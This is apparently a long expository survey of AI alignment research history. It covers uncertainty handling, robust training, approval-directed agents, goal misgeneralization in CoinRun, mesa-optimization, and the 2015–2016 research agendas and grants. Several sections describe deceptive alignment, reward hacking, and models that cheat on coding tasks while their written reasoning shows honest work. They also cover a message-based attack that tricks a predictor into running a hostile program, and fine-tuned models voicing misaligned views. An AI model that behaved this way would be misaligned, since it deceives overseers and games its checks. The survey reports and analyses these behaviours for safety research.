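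The simplest kind of monitoring is to let a model abstain when it is unsure. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to ask a person, the model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. This requires good calibration, meaning that the model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) records that researchers had done fairly little on calibration compared with accuracy. Part of the reason was that calibration, unlike accuracy, cannot be judged from a single prediction.

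Calibration can also fail when the data shift. The ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of adversarially altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Given that average, a rule to request help below 90% confidence would have missed at least three quarters of those mistakes.

In "knows what it knows" learning, the learner must either give a correct answer or admit that it doesn't know, and it may admit this only a limited number of times. This is a stricter requirement than reporting a confidence score. The learner can meet it by keeping a list of every rule that fits the data so far and answering only when they all agree. For a cleaning robot in a kitchen with pale tiles and dark dirt, the rules "clean up dirt" and "clean up dark patches" agree until the robot reaches a clean black tile. The rules then disagree, so the robot asks whether to clean it. The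 answer eliminates at least one rule. With $N$ rules, one of which is right, the robot will ask at most $N-1$ questions and never make a mistake.

This guarantee is unusual because it holds for any sequence of situations, even if the distribution changes completely. But $N$ can be enormous. If each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters could take only two values, there would be $2^{60{,}000{,}000}$ rules, so a limit of $N-1$ questions would be useless in practice. The guarantee also requires the right rule to be on the list. If every rule on the list classifies a puddle of bleach as water, the rules won't disagree, so the robot will mop it up without asking.

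Anomaly detection measures how unusual an input is, without using the model's answer. A program estimates how common each kind of input was in training and raises an alarm when the estimate for a new input falls below a threshold. Because this method doesn't need a list of what might go wrong, it is the most natural remedy for unknown unknowns.

False alarms are the main practical problem with such a detector. Suppose a robot looks at 10,000 tiles a day, and five of them show something new. A detector that catches four of the five and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest will raise about 104 alarms a day, only four of them real. Most owners would turn it off within a week. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would miss more of the new cases. It can also miss an adversarial example, because a photograph changed by less than two brightness levels is very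 close to a normal one.

### Training for the worst case

Designers can also try to make a system cope with a shift that it doesn't notice. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes the usual way to do this. The engineer chooses an "ambiguity set" $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions close to the training distribution, and trains the model to do well on the worst of them:

$$\min_h\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}(h)]$$

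*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) analysed one version of distributionally robust learning, in which an imaginary adversary changes how much each training example counts and the model minimizes the resulting loss.

In the tile example, suppose a second classifier has an error of 6% by day and 8% by night.

| Classifier | Day | Night | Training mix (10% night) | Worst mix allowed (50% night) |
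|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| Second | 6% | 8% | 6.2% | 7% |

Ordinary training selects the first, while worst-case training selects the second. The second does 1.2 percentage points worse if nothing changes and 6 points better if owners run the robot at night half the time. That seems a worthwhile trade-off for a robot that might damage something.

But the adversary can only reweight examples that exist. If the engineer never photographed a carpet, no weighting will include one. She also has to choose how large a shift to allow, and a model trained for every conceivable shift may do badly on the likely ones. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that approaches across the field rest on assumptions about how the training and test data are related. Worst-case training is a good remedy for known unknowns,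 but its guarantee covers only the distributions in the ambiguity set.

Recent work has strengthened such guarantees without removing that limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* considers training data that are partly corrupt and also differ from the data in use. If a share $\epsilon$ of the data is corrupt, its method estimates the worst-case loss to within an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, under a condition on how widely the data vary. Reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% would therefore halve the guaranteed error. The paper calls this the first rigorous guarantee with an efficient method for both problems together. That such a basic result came only in 2025 suggests that the theory is still far from covering a chatbot or a household robot.

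### An optimizer that looks for errors

When Steinhardt shared his essay online, the cryptographer Wei Dai objected that a powerful AI would seek out new conditions, rather than just encounter them as the discussion so far has assumed. If the AI maximizes a utility function learned from people, a single error in that function could be enough to cause failure, however far it lies from the training data, because the AI might eventually become powerful enough to reach that point and prefer it to everything else.

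Wei Dai argued that the average error of existing machine learning algorithms can grow badly when the inputs shift slightly, while a utility function that is safe to maximize would need a worst-case error of zero. Its average error would even have to be "negative", because the system has to correct the mistakes of the people who supply the training data.

Adversarial examples are good evidence for part of the concern that a capable planner would exploit errors in a learned objective. A simple optimizer altered photographs so that a trained classifier labeled them ostriches, and it found such an error within a small change of every image it tried. The planner would be running the same kind of search if the learned function judged whether an outcome looks like what people want. However, a planner can't control the world as precisely as a program can edit pixels, so some of the function's errors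 will be out of its reach.

The demand for zero error is too strong. Let $U$ be the true utility and $\hat U$ the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than $\epsilon$. If $a^*$ is the best plan and $\hat a$ is the plan that the machine picks, then

$$U(\hat a) \ \ge\ \hat U(\hat a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \hat U(a^*) - \epsilon \ \ge\ U(a^*) - 2\epsilon$$

The middle step holds because the machine picks whatever scores highest on $\hat U$. If $\hat U$ is never off by more than 0.5, the chosen plan is at most 1 point worse than the best one, however thoroughly the machine searches. Among larger errors, the dangerous ones are overestimates. A function that badly underrates some distant outcome only makes the machine avoid it, which does little harm as long as the function rates some other good plan correctly.

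This reply is weaker than it seems, because nobody knows how to keep the error small everywhere. A realistic learner is accurate on average over the sort of plans that people consider, but it may be very wrong about a few others, and Wei Dai's objection still applies to those.

A different reply is to stop maximizing. Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda, analysed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those a person might try, and picks at random from the top share $q$ according to the learned utility. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, so for any cost that is never negative,

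$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{cost}]$$

If one human plan in a million is a disaster that the learned function rates highest, a maximizer that considers every plan will choose it. A quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ will choose it at most one time in 10,000, but over 1,000 independent decisions the risk could still reach about 10%. The quantilizer also rarely chooses plans that a person would almost never think of, and finding such plans is much of the reason for wanting a very capable machine.

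Christiano aimed to design systems that could tolerate some errors. Wei Dai wasn't sure that this justified the added complexity and lost efficiency, since it might need guarantees that were nearly as hard to get. In 2018 Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets something new and performs badly, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. He thought people couldn't prevent every benign failure and didn't need to, but he hoped they could rule out the malign ones.

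He conceded that the distinction does not hold for the design Wei Dai had in mind. If a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies that prediction, even a slight error leads it to use its intelligence against her. He placed his hope in systems that accept correction and in overseers clever enough to recognize a malign failure.

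To find failures, Christiano suggested training an adversary to search for inputs that would cause a catastrophe, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had done with digits. He also gave an example of why this might not be enough. If it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure, a day of searching would find 16 failures, and a year would find only 24.

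## What the proposals assumed about the learned model's own objectives

A malign failure requires a system that competently pursues something its makers didn't intend. Training a system on the wrong reward can cause this, and most of the early proposals tried to prevent that mistake. But even when the reward is right, a model can learn an objective that differs from it, as with the robot that scrubs dark patches instead of dirt. Few of the proposals treated this as a separate problem.

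### Where each proposal puts the objective

The formula that defines Dewey's value learner includes the candidate utility functions, so the agent can't pursue anything else. Its designers can supply bad candidates or a bad rule for weighing evidence, but the agent always acts on the utility it infers. Similarly, the robot in an assistance game is defined to play its best strategy for the human's reward.

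Inverse reinforcement learning hides the question in a later step. It produces a reward function, and someone then has to turn that into a policy. Abbeel and Ng gave the inferred weights to a reinforcement learner and assumed that it would return the best policy for them. In a world with a few hundred states, a program can calculate that policy exactly and the assumption is harmless. With a deep network, training instead looks for parameters $\theta$ that do well on the training distribution:

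$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{training}}\big[\text{return of } \pi_\theta \text{ from } s \text{ under } R\big]$$

This expression describes training and includes $R$, but the trained policy $\pi_{\theta^*}$ only turns observations into actions and doesn't contain $R$. If two sets of parameters earn the same return in training, the expression doesn't determine which one training will find, and the two policies may behave very differently outside training.

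Christiano's definition leaves the same gap. His Arbital essay on abstract approval-direction compares an agent that maximizes $V(a)$, how good the operator would consider action $a$ upon reflection, with one that maximizes a utility function $U$. The comparison concerns which function is easier and safer to specify. In both designs, the finished agent maximizes whatever function it is given.

The importance of this depends on which part of the system does the maximizing. In TAMER, only the predictor of human ratings was learned, and people wrote the program that picks the action with the highest predicted rating. In the 2017 experiments with human comparisons, training adjusted a policy network until it earned a high predicted reward, but nothing in the finished policy had to refer to that reward.

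| Proposal | Where people's wishes enter | Where a different learned objective could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Candidate utility functions and the rule for evidence | Nowhere in the ideal agent, but in any network trained to approximate it |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The inferred reward | The step that trains a policy on that reward |
| TAMER, and approval-direction with a hand-written choice rule | The overseer's ratings | The model that predicts the ratings |
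| Rare reviews and learning from comparisons | The scores, or a reward learned from them | The policy, wherever the scored cases fit more than one aim |

### Approval and reproductive fitness

Christiano noticed the problem in 2014. His Arbital essay on approval-directed agents considers engineers who treat possible agents as black boxes and search for one that behaves intelligently. The engineers could select the agents that earned the most approval in test cases, but he warned that such agents would not necessarily maximize approval in general, "any more than humans are reliable reproductive-fitness-maximizers".

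Natural selection is a search of this kind, because it favoured genes for their results, regardless of anyone's motives. It produced people who want food, sex and company. For most of human history these wants led to children, but with contraception they often don't. Soares used the same comparison in *The Value Learning Problem* in 2015, but to argue that a system can understand a goal without adopting it. Christiano's point was that an agent can pass every test and still have an aim that leads to different results in other conditions.

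He added that selecting for an agent that pursues any particular goal would raise the same problem, so the problem was not specific to approval. He found a black-box search worrying but unlikely, and expected engineers to use one mainly for components, such as a network that identifies objects for a navigation system. That forecast looks poor now, because developers train single large networks on the quality of their outputs and understand little of what happens inside, which is uncomfortably close to the search he described.

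The analogy with evolution shows only that a search can produce minds with aims of their own, because it has happened once. Engineers also have advantages that evolution lacked. They can score individual actions rather than a lifetime's offspring, and they can add training cases in which the right and wrong aims lead to different behaviour, though only if they already suspect the wrong aim.

### Goals inside the predictor

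Arthur, the approval-directed agent, has to predict what Hugh would approve of. If Arthur chooses each calculation because it will improve the prediction, the agent still has a goal guiding its internal reasoning, which is to predict accurately.

Christiano's answer was to apply the rule again, so that Arthur should do a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to do it highly. Christiano argued that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly add up to behaviour he approves of, just as steps that each maximize some quantity add up to behaviour that maximizes it. This is a strong condition, since people often agree to a series of small steps and dislike the result. Christiano also acknowledged that an agent made of approved parts might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, although he considered this an advantage.

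A program can't check every operation for Hugh's approval. To work out whether Hugh would approve of copying a number from one register to another, a computer has to copy numbers between registers, and each of those copies would need approval too. Christiano replied that at the lowest levels a program follows its instructions or some simple heuristic. Somebody chose the heuristic because it tends to lead to approved actions, but the program follows it without reasoning about approval. Goal-directed programs also rely on low-level instructions and heuristics to avoid a similar regress.

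This works well for the kind of program he had in mind. For example, he had recently written a function that picked one of two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could instead have labeled cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. But a large network has no such function whose cases a person could label. Gradient descent selects the network's heuristics by their effect on the output, so the regress ends in heuristics that nobody has approved.

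In 2015, Christiano pointed out that gradient methods and trial and error work backwards from the desired output, so in a sense they inherently optimize external behaviour. He asked whether people could change training so that human feedback also adjusted internal processes, or build systems with a separate module for reasoning about decisions and impose extra requirements on that module. He had no theory of how a system made from approval-directed parts would behave as a whole, and he wasn't sure that anyone would find a clean one.

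A partial modern version is the process reward model, which scores a model's intermediate reasoning steps as well as its final answer. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for these models comes mostly from mathematics. That evidence suggests they improve supervision of steps that someone can check one at a time, but doesn't show that they would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

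### A learner that suspects a simulation

Christiano's *Of simulations and inductive definitions* describes a program called A that manages a user's computer by predicting what she would do and doing the same. In 1% of cases a person makes the decision instead, and those decisions are A's training data.

A receives a message telling it to run a program P. If A does, P will start $N$ copies of A, each in A's exact current state. Whenever one of these copies would consult a person, a program X answers instead, and X responds to this message by running P. The message also says that someone may already have attacked A's computer in this way, in which case P is already running.

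The user would delete the message. But if A predicts whatever will answer in her place, and it is inside the simulation, the correct prediction is "run P". A therefore runs P with a probability $p$ equal to the chance that it is being simulated. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an earlier attack. The simulation exists if there was an attack or if A runs P, which has probability $\varepsilon + p - \varepsilon p$, and in that case $N$ of the $N+1$ instances of A are copies. So

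$$p = (\varepsilon + p - \varepsilon p)\,\frac{N}{N+1}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = \frac{\varepsilon N}{1+\varepsilon N}$$

If A gives an earlier attack a one-in-a-million chance and the message threatens a billion copies, then $\varepsilon N$ is 1,000 and A runs P with 99.9% probability.

The scenario is far-fetched, but it relies on an ordinary ambiguity. The objectives "do what the user would do" and "do what the source of my training data would do" fit every training example equally well, and they first differ on the message.

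More training might help. Engineers could run many copies of A that they later delete, so that A learns to expect that it is on the one "real" computer. But A might instead learn to expect experiences that nobody will erase, which also fits the data and which an attacker could exploit. Sharing data between systems is more promising. If a million systems face the message at once and people review 0.001% of decisions, they correct about ten systems immediately and the rest can learn from those, unless the systems that failed have already done something irreversible. Christiano also suggested a watchdog that calls the user whenever it sees more than a one-in-a-million chance that she would consider an action a critical failure. Then the system needs to keep only a tiny probability of not being simulated, which takes about as much evidence as 20 coin flips.

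The fixes he liked best depend on insight into how the system reasons. Designers would build a system that knows simulated copies of it may exist and doesn't change its behaviour because of them. He thought the problem probably didn't rule out the approach, partly because it should appear in fairly weak systems long before it became catastrophic.

*Active learning for opaque predictors* treats the same worry as a question about data. A rival hypothesis, such as being in a simulation, might make different predictions from the intended one in only a few situations. The predictor can rule out the rival once people give feedback on one of those situations, so the task is to find one quickly. This assumes that the learner drops a hypothesis after one counterexample, but a neural network may need many.

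### What to assume about a model's concepts

Many researchers hoped that future systems would learn human concepts from unlabeled data, so that people could use those concepts to state goals. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano advised against counting on this. He thought alignment researchers should assume they could train a system to do well at tasks where they could give feedback, and should avoid strong assumptions about its internal representations. Researchers could already run experiments on reinforcement learning, but nobody knew what unsupervised learning would look like.

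Christiano's example was a system trained on people's labels to recognize scenes that contain humans. A more sophisticated system should reproduce those labels more closely, including their mistakes. Until researchers knew more, he wouldn't rely on the hope that it would instead identify the scenes that "really" contain humans, even where people would get it wrong.

The advice has held up only in part. Language models do learn a great deal from unlabeled text and can follow instructions in ordinary language, much as the researchers he disagreed with had expected. He also expected conceptual understanding, and objected only to detailed assumptions about it. He was right that a system with a concept of what people want won't necessarily act on it.

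His own way of predicting a system's behaviour, which was to ask what behaviours would optimize the training objective, also has a gap. Very different behaviours can optimize that objective equally well on the training data, which is the difficulty with learned objectives. He came closer to addressing this in *Handling adversarial errors*, where he wrote that if engineers train a system for a month and release a fixed version, "we may not have trained the function we expect to have trained", because the data may leave a key ambiguity unresolved. His remedy was to keep giving feedback after release.

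### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents generalize. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so there are plenty of new ones for testing.

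In a game where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that plays perfectly might have learned either "get the coin" or "go right". Both aims earn the same reward on every level, so the reward can't favour either.

Suppose engineers move the coin to a random place in a share $f$ of the training levels. An agent that goes right will still hit it by accident with some probability $h$. If the coin is worth 10 points and the agents are otherwise equally skilled, the coin-seeker's average lead is

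$$10 \times f \times (1-h)$$

With $f = 2\%$ and $h = 55\%$, that is 0.09 points per level. Training now favours the coin-seeker, but an engineer watching only the average score would hardly notice the difference between the two.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), training agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with the coin always at the end, then moving it. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they hadn't ignored it completely. When the coin was in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents did much better.

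Even 2% is about 2,000 levels, many more than the single correction that would be enough for Christiano's ideal predictor. How much variety an agent needs also depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the test and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where Langosco and colleagues put the reward, a piece of cheese, in one corner, the agent kept relying on location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

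When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that just moved and jumped to the right at random. Their company's proprietary method examined levels with moved coins, without any rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions. After a person chose between them, a new agent reached 71.70%. An agent that maximized the average of the two, much as Dewey's value learner would, reached 65.42% without anyone having to choose. These gains are useful, but the method needs examples from the new conditions, which engineers won't have if they don't foresee the change.

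The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin in CoinRun as its example of "goal misgeneralisation". It distinguishes this from giving a system an imperfect goal, and the reward in CoinRun was correct throughout.

Langosco and colleagues also asked which wrong objective the agents had learned. Their agents had an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. An actor seeking the positions the critic valued most would have stopped or turned back, so training on one reward had produced different proxies in the actor and the critic.

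They suggested that a model might learn a proxy instead of the intended objective because the proxy may depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. An animal eats every day but reproduces only a few times, so a taste for rich food is much easier to acquire than a desire for descendants. This partly provides the explanation of training that the early analogies lacked, but it doesn't predict which proxy a particular network will learn.

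### Mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced most of the vocabulary now used for this problem. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer because it searches through parameters. If the network that training finds also runs its own search, that network is a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below".

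The base objective is the one used in training, and the mesa-objective is the one that the network's own search uses. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what people want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. In one example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it later encounters blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to either.

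They were particularly worried about "deceptive alignment", in which a model learns what the training objective is and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Such a model could do well in training as long as that helped it. More tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish it from a model that pursued the objective for its own sake. This makes the problem much harder to detect than the one in the coin example, where moving one object is enough to reveal it.

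Hubinger and colleagues also used the evolution analogy, but wrote that they did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They hoped to replace an earlier term, "optimization daemons", which came from discussions of humans and evolution. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of these concerns to at least 2016. Christiano's remark about fitness is older, but he didn't describe a network that runs its own search. The coin experiment doesn't demonstrate such a network either, since an agent can go right competently without comparing any plans. Langosco and colleagues said explicitly that the experiment was not such a demonstration.

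Having separate terms for outer and inner alignment made it harder for a proposal to ignore the learned model's own objectives. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assessed each design on both and wrote that most of the literature on individual approaches had neglected inner alignment. One design was to train an agent by reinforcement learning and then inspect it. He thought the inspection might well catch a simple proxy objective but would probably miss a model that was trying to fool the inspection tools.

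### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Recent evidence on language models is less clear-cut than the coin example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a small set of examples, to write insecure code. The models then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能* (2026), a version of GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after this training. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

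*Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier report of the work by Betley and colleagues, found that the effect disappeared when the training examples gave the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as a class on computer security. The models had therefore learned something broader than a coding habit, but the researchers could not fully explain what it was.

Nobody chooses to train a product on insecure code, so it would be more worrying if ordinary training could have the same effect. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with models anyone can download, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

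In one version, the prompt described ways to cheat on the coding tasks and instructed the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In another version, the models read roughly 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats, and the prompt did not mention the cheats. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The misalignment that followed was much less regular. The table shows the synthetic-document runs in which models learned to cheat. The overall score is an average over six tests, so the last column can be calculated from the other two.

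| Model and run | Overall misalignment score | Score on the Frame Colleague test | Average on the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the effect comes from one test, and the two runs of the smaller model differ widely on it. The cause isn't entirely clear. Olmo 32B and one of the GPT-OSS models became more misaligned just from reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. A comparison version of Olmo 7B, which couldn't cheat in training, also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The results support the claim that learning to cheat can spread to other behaviour, but a developer couldn't use them to predict how far it will spread in a new model.

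In several runs, the models still tried to solve the problem properly in their written reasoning and then submitted a cheat. This matters for Christiano's hope of supervising internal decisions, because an overseer who approved each written step would have approved reasoning that did not match what the model submitted.

### Does a trained model have an objective?

Sceptics doubt that "what the model pursues" refers to anything stable. Hubinger and colleagues partly conceded this at the start, noting that a trained network might contain no objective at all, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without trying to. One can always invent a reward that fits whatever a system does, but it predicts nothing new.

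Some of the evidence fits the sceptics' view. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward by opening chests with keys. Chests were plentiful in training and keys scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need, and sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. "Collect keys" is a fair summary of this behaviour, but an agent with a settled goal and a good model of its world wouldn't try to reach the pictures.

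Language models look even less settled. *Emergent Misalignment* also describes models that learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and were misaligned only then. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the misalignment "broad (yet uneven)". They could partly predict a fine-tuned model's scores on particular questions from the original model's internal activity before any narrow training. This suggests that fine-tuning partly strengthens existing tendencies, and that these vary from one question to the next. A model with a single new goal should have behaved more consistently.

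But the sceptical view has trouble explaining the permeable-wall result. "Go right" correctly predicted what the CoinRun agent would do in a new situation all 114 times, while "get the coin" and "reach the wall" both failed. A description that predicts behaviour this well can fairly be called an objective, at least within that game. Langosco and colleagues proposed a similar but formal test, which compares how probable an agent's path is for something seeking one of many possible goals and for a device following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, paths that headed for the goal's old location were about eight million times as probable for the goal-seeker. However, the researchers had scripted those paths, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so the test can't yet settle the question for a language model.

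The dispute matters most for deceptive alignment, which requires an aim that persists from training into use. The uneven results of 2025 and 2026 are some evidence against such an aim in the models researchers have examined this way, but hardly any evidence against one in more capable models. Other harms don't require such a stable aim. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* warns that on a long task, a slight mismatch between what developers intended and what a model learned can affect many later steps before anyone notices.

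## From scattered proposals to the research agendas of 2015 and 2016

At the end of 2014, the proposals for aligning learned systems were spread across blog posts, workshop papers and technical reports, and researchers who worked on the same problem often called it by different names. Over the next two years, several of them wrote research agendas that organized the problems into lists. The first was very broad and came with an open letter and funding. Two more followed in 2016, both mainly about machine learning.

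### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston organization founded in 2014, held a conference in January 2015 called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It also published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the founders of DeepMind and heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

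*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* gives the details. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted it with input from people at the conference. Much of it covers topics unrelated to alignment: unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons, and liability when a self-driving car crashes. The computer science part uses the same four headings for near-term systems and then for much more capable ones.

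| Heading | Question | Where learning enters |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Engineers have to prove things about behaviour that depends on future data |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Learned concepts may fail in new contexts, but a system might also learn what people value |
| Security | How can people prevent unauthorized manipulation? | Defenders can use learning to detect intrusions, and attackers can use it too |
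| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Hardly at all |

Formal verification had already worked for some ordinary software, such as seL4, an operating system core that its makers had checked mathematically against a specification. Such proofs assume a fixed and known machine. A robot's designers know only part of its surroundings, so they let it learn the rest, which makes the proof much harder. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggested proving only that the system acts correctly given the information it has. They also hoped to combine guarantees about separate components, but a single large network has no such components.

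Value learning and inverse reinforcement learning fit under validity. Researchers can prove that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification is right, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

The section on control is mostly about systems that have a reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown because this helps them finish a task. It takes the task as given and doesn't cover the possibility that training could produce a different one.

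The three argued for work on such distant problems by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. The comparison supports a modest investment but doesn't show which research would help.

### What the first grants paid for

Elon Musk pledged $10 million after seeing who had signed the letter, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the Future of Life Institute selected 37. It announced about $7 million in grants, although its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million, or about $176,000 per project. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

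Machine learning was only part of the programme. The recommended grants to Christiano, Owain Evans and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang add up to $532,372, about 8% of the total.

Christiano's $50,000 grant was for his work on counterfactual oversight. Kumar's profile of him lists three summer-school courses and no papers. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges the grant's support for him, so the money helped pay for one of the agendas of 2016.

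Evans received $227,212 to develop algorithms that infer the preferences of people who plan badly or act inconsistently. He promised to test the algorithms on real-world data and to study whether they could learn the whole of human values. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, lists two papers. One is the study of Alice, Beth and the donut store. The other added people who plan by rough simulation or look only a short way ahead, and showed that a program that assumes optimal planning can be wrong about their preferences by any amount. Both papers used simple constructed scenarios rather than the promised real-world data.

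Evans and his colleagues also wrote an online textbook on inverse reinforcement learning and began a project called "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals". The project addressed a problem very similar to Christiano's problem of supervising a learner with rare judgements, so the two lines of work were already merging.

Russell also had a grant. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) says that he and Evans worked on better methods of inverse reinforcement learning. Russell's group published its paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016.

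Liang received a $255,160 grant for "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, describes Liang's example of a self-driving system that fits its training data without understanding the values behind the desired behaviour. In 2016 Liang and Steinhardt wrote a paper on estimating a model's error rate from unlabeled data. Such an estimate would let engineers detect a failure after a distribution shift.

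This sounds impossible, but a simple case shows how it can work. Suppose three tile classifiers make their mistakes independently, each is right more often than not, and each is equally accurate on dirty and clean tiles. If classifier $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, then classifiers $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \quad\text{so}\quad 2a_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

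Combining the three pairs gives

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

If the three pairs of classifiers agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of tiles, the right side is $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so the first classifier must be right 90% of the time, a result that requires no labeled tiles. The method's weakness is that it assumes the classifiers make errors independently. If all three mistake shadows for dirt, they will agree with each other and look more accurate than they are.

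Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a grant for systems that diagnose their own failures in new situations. He told Kumar that early AI research had studied "known knowns" such as chess, and that starting in the 1980s, probability had let researchers study "known unknowns"; his project was about unknown unknowns.

### Five problems for experimenters

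*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong. The designers might have written the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. They might know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, which is the problem of "scalable oversight". Or the objective might be right, but the learning process could cause trouble through unsafe exploration or distributional shift.

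A cleaning robot causes a side effect if it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Designers can't list every possible vase, so they might penalize change in general. With a task reward $R$, a penalty weight $\lambda$ and a measure of distance $d$ between states, the robot would maximize

$$R(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

But $s_0$ is the state of the room at the start, so if the owner moves her chair, the robot has a reason to move it back. Comparing $s_t$ with the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing fixes this, because the chair would have moved anyway. This comparison creates a new problem if the robot is carrying a heavy box, since suddenly doing nothing may be the most destructive option.

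Another idea was to penalize "empowerment", which measures in bits how much an agent's choice of actions can determine what happens next. This fails because empowerment doesn't measure the size of an effect. A button that cuts power to a million homes gives an agent only two choices, so it counts as one bit.

The robot can also hack its reward. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally tracks cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues listed six causes and ten possible remedies. One remedy was to cap the reward, which removes the incentive to pursue rare, very large rewards but doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. Another was to plant "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and to stop any agent that exploits one.

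For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took up Christiano's semi-supervised reinforcement learning. It suggested a very simple first test, which was to show an agent its reward in only a random 10% of episodes and see whether it learns nearly as fast as usual. A harder version would use Atari games in which the agent could alter the displayed score without changing the real one.

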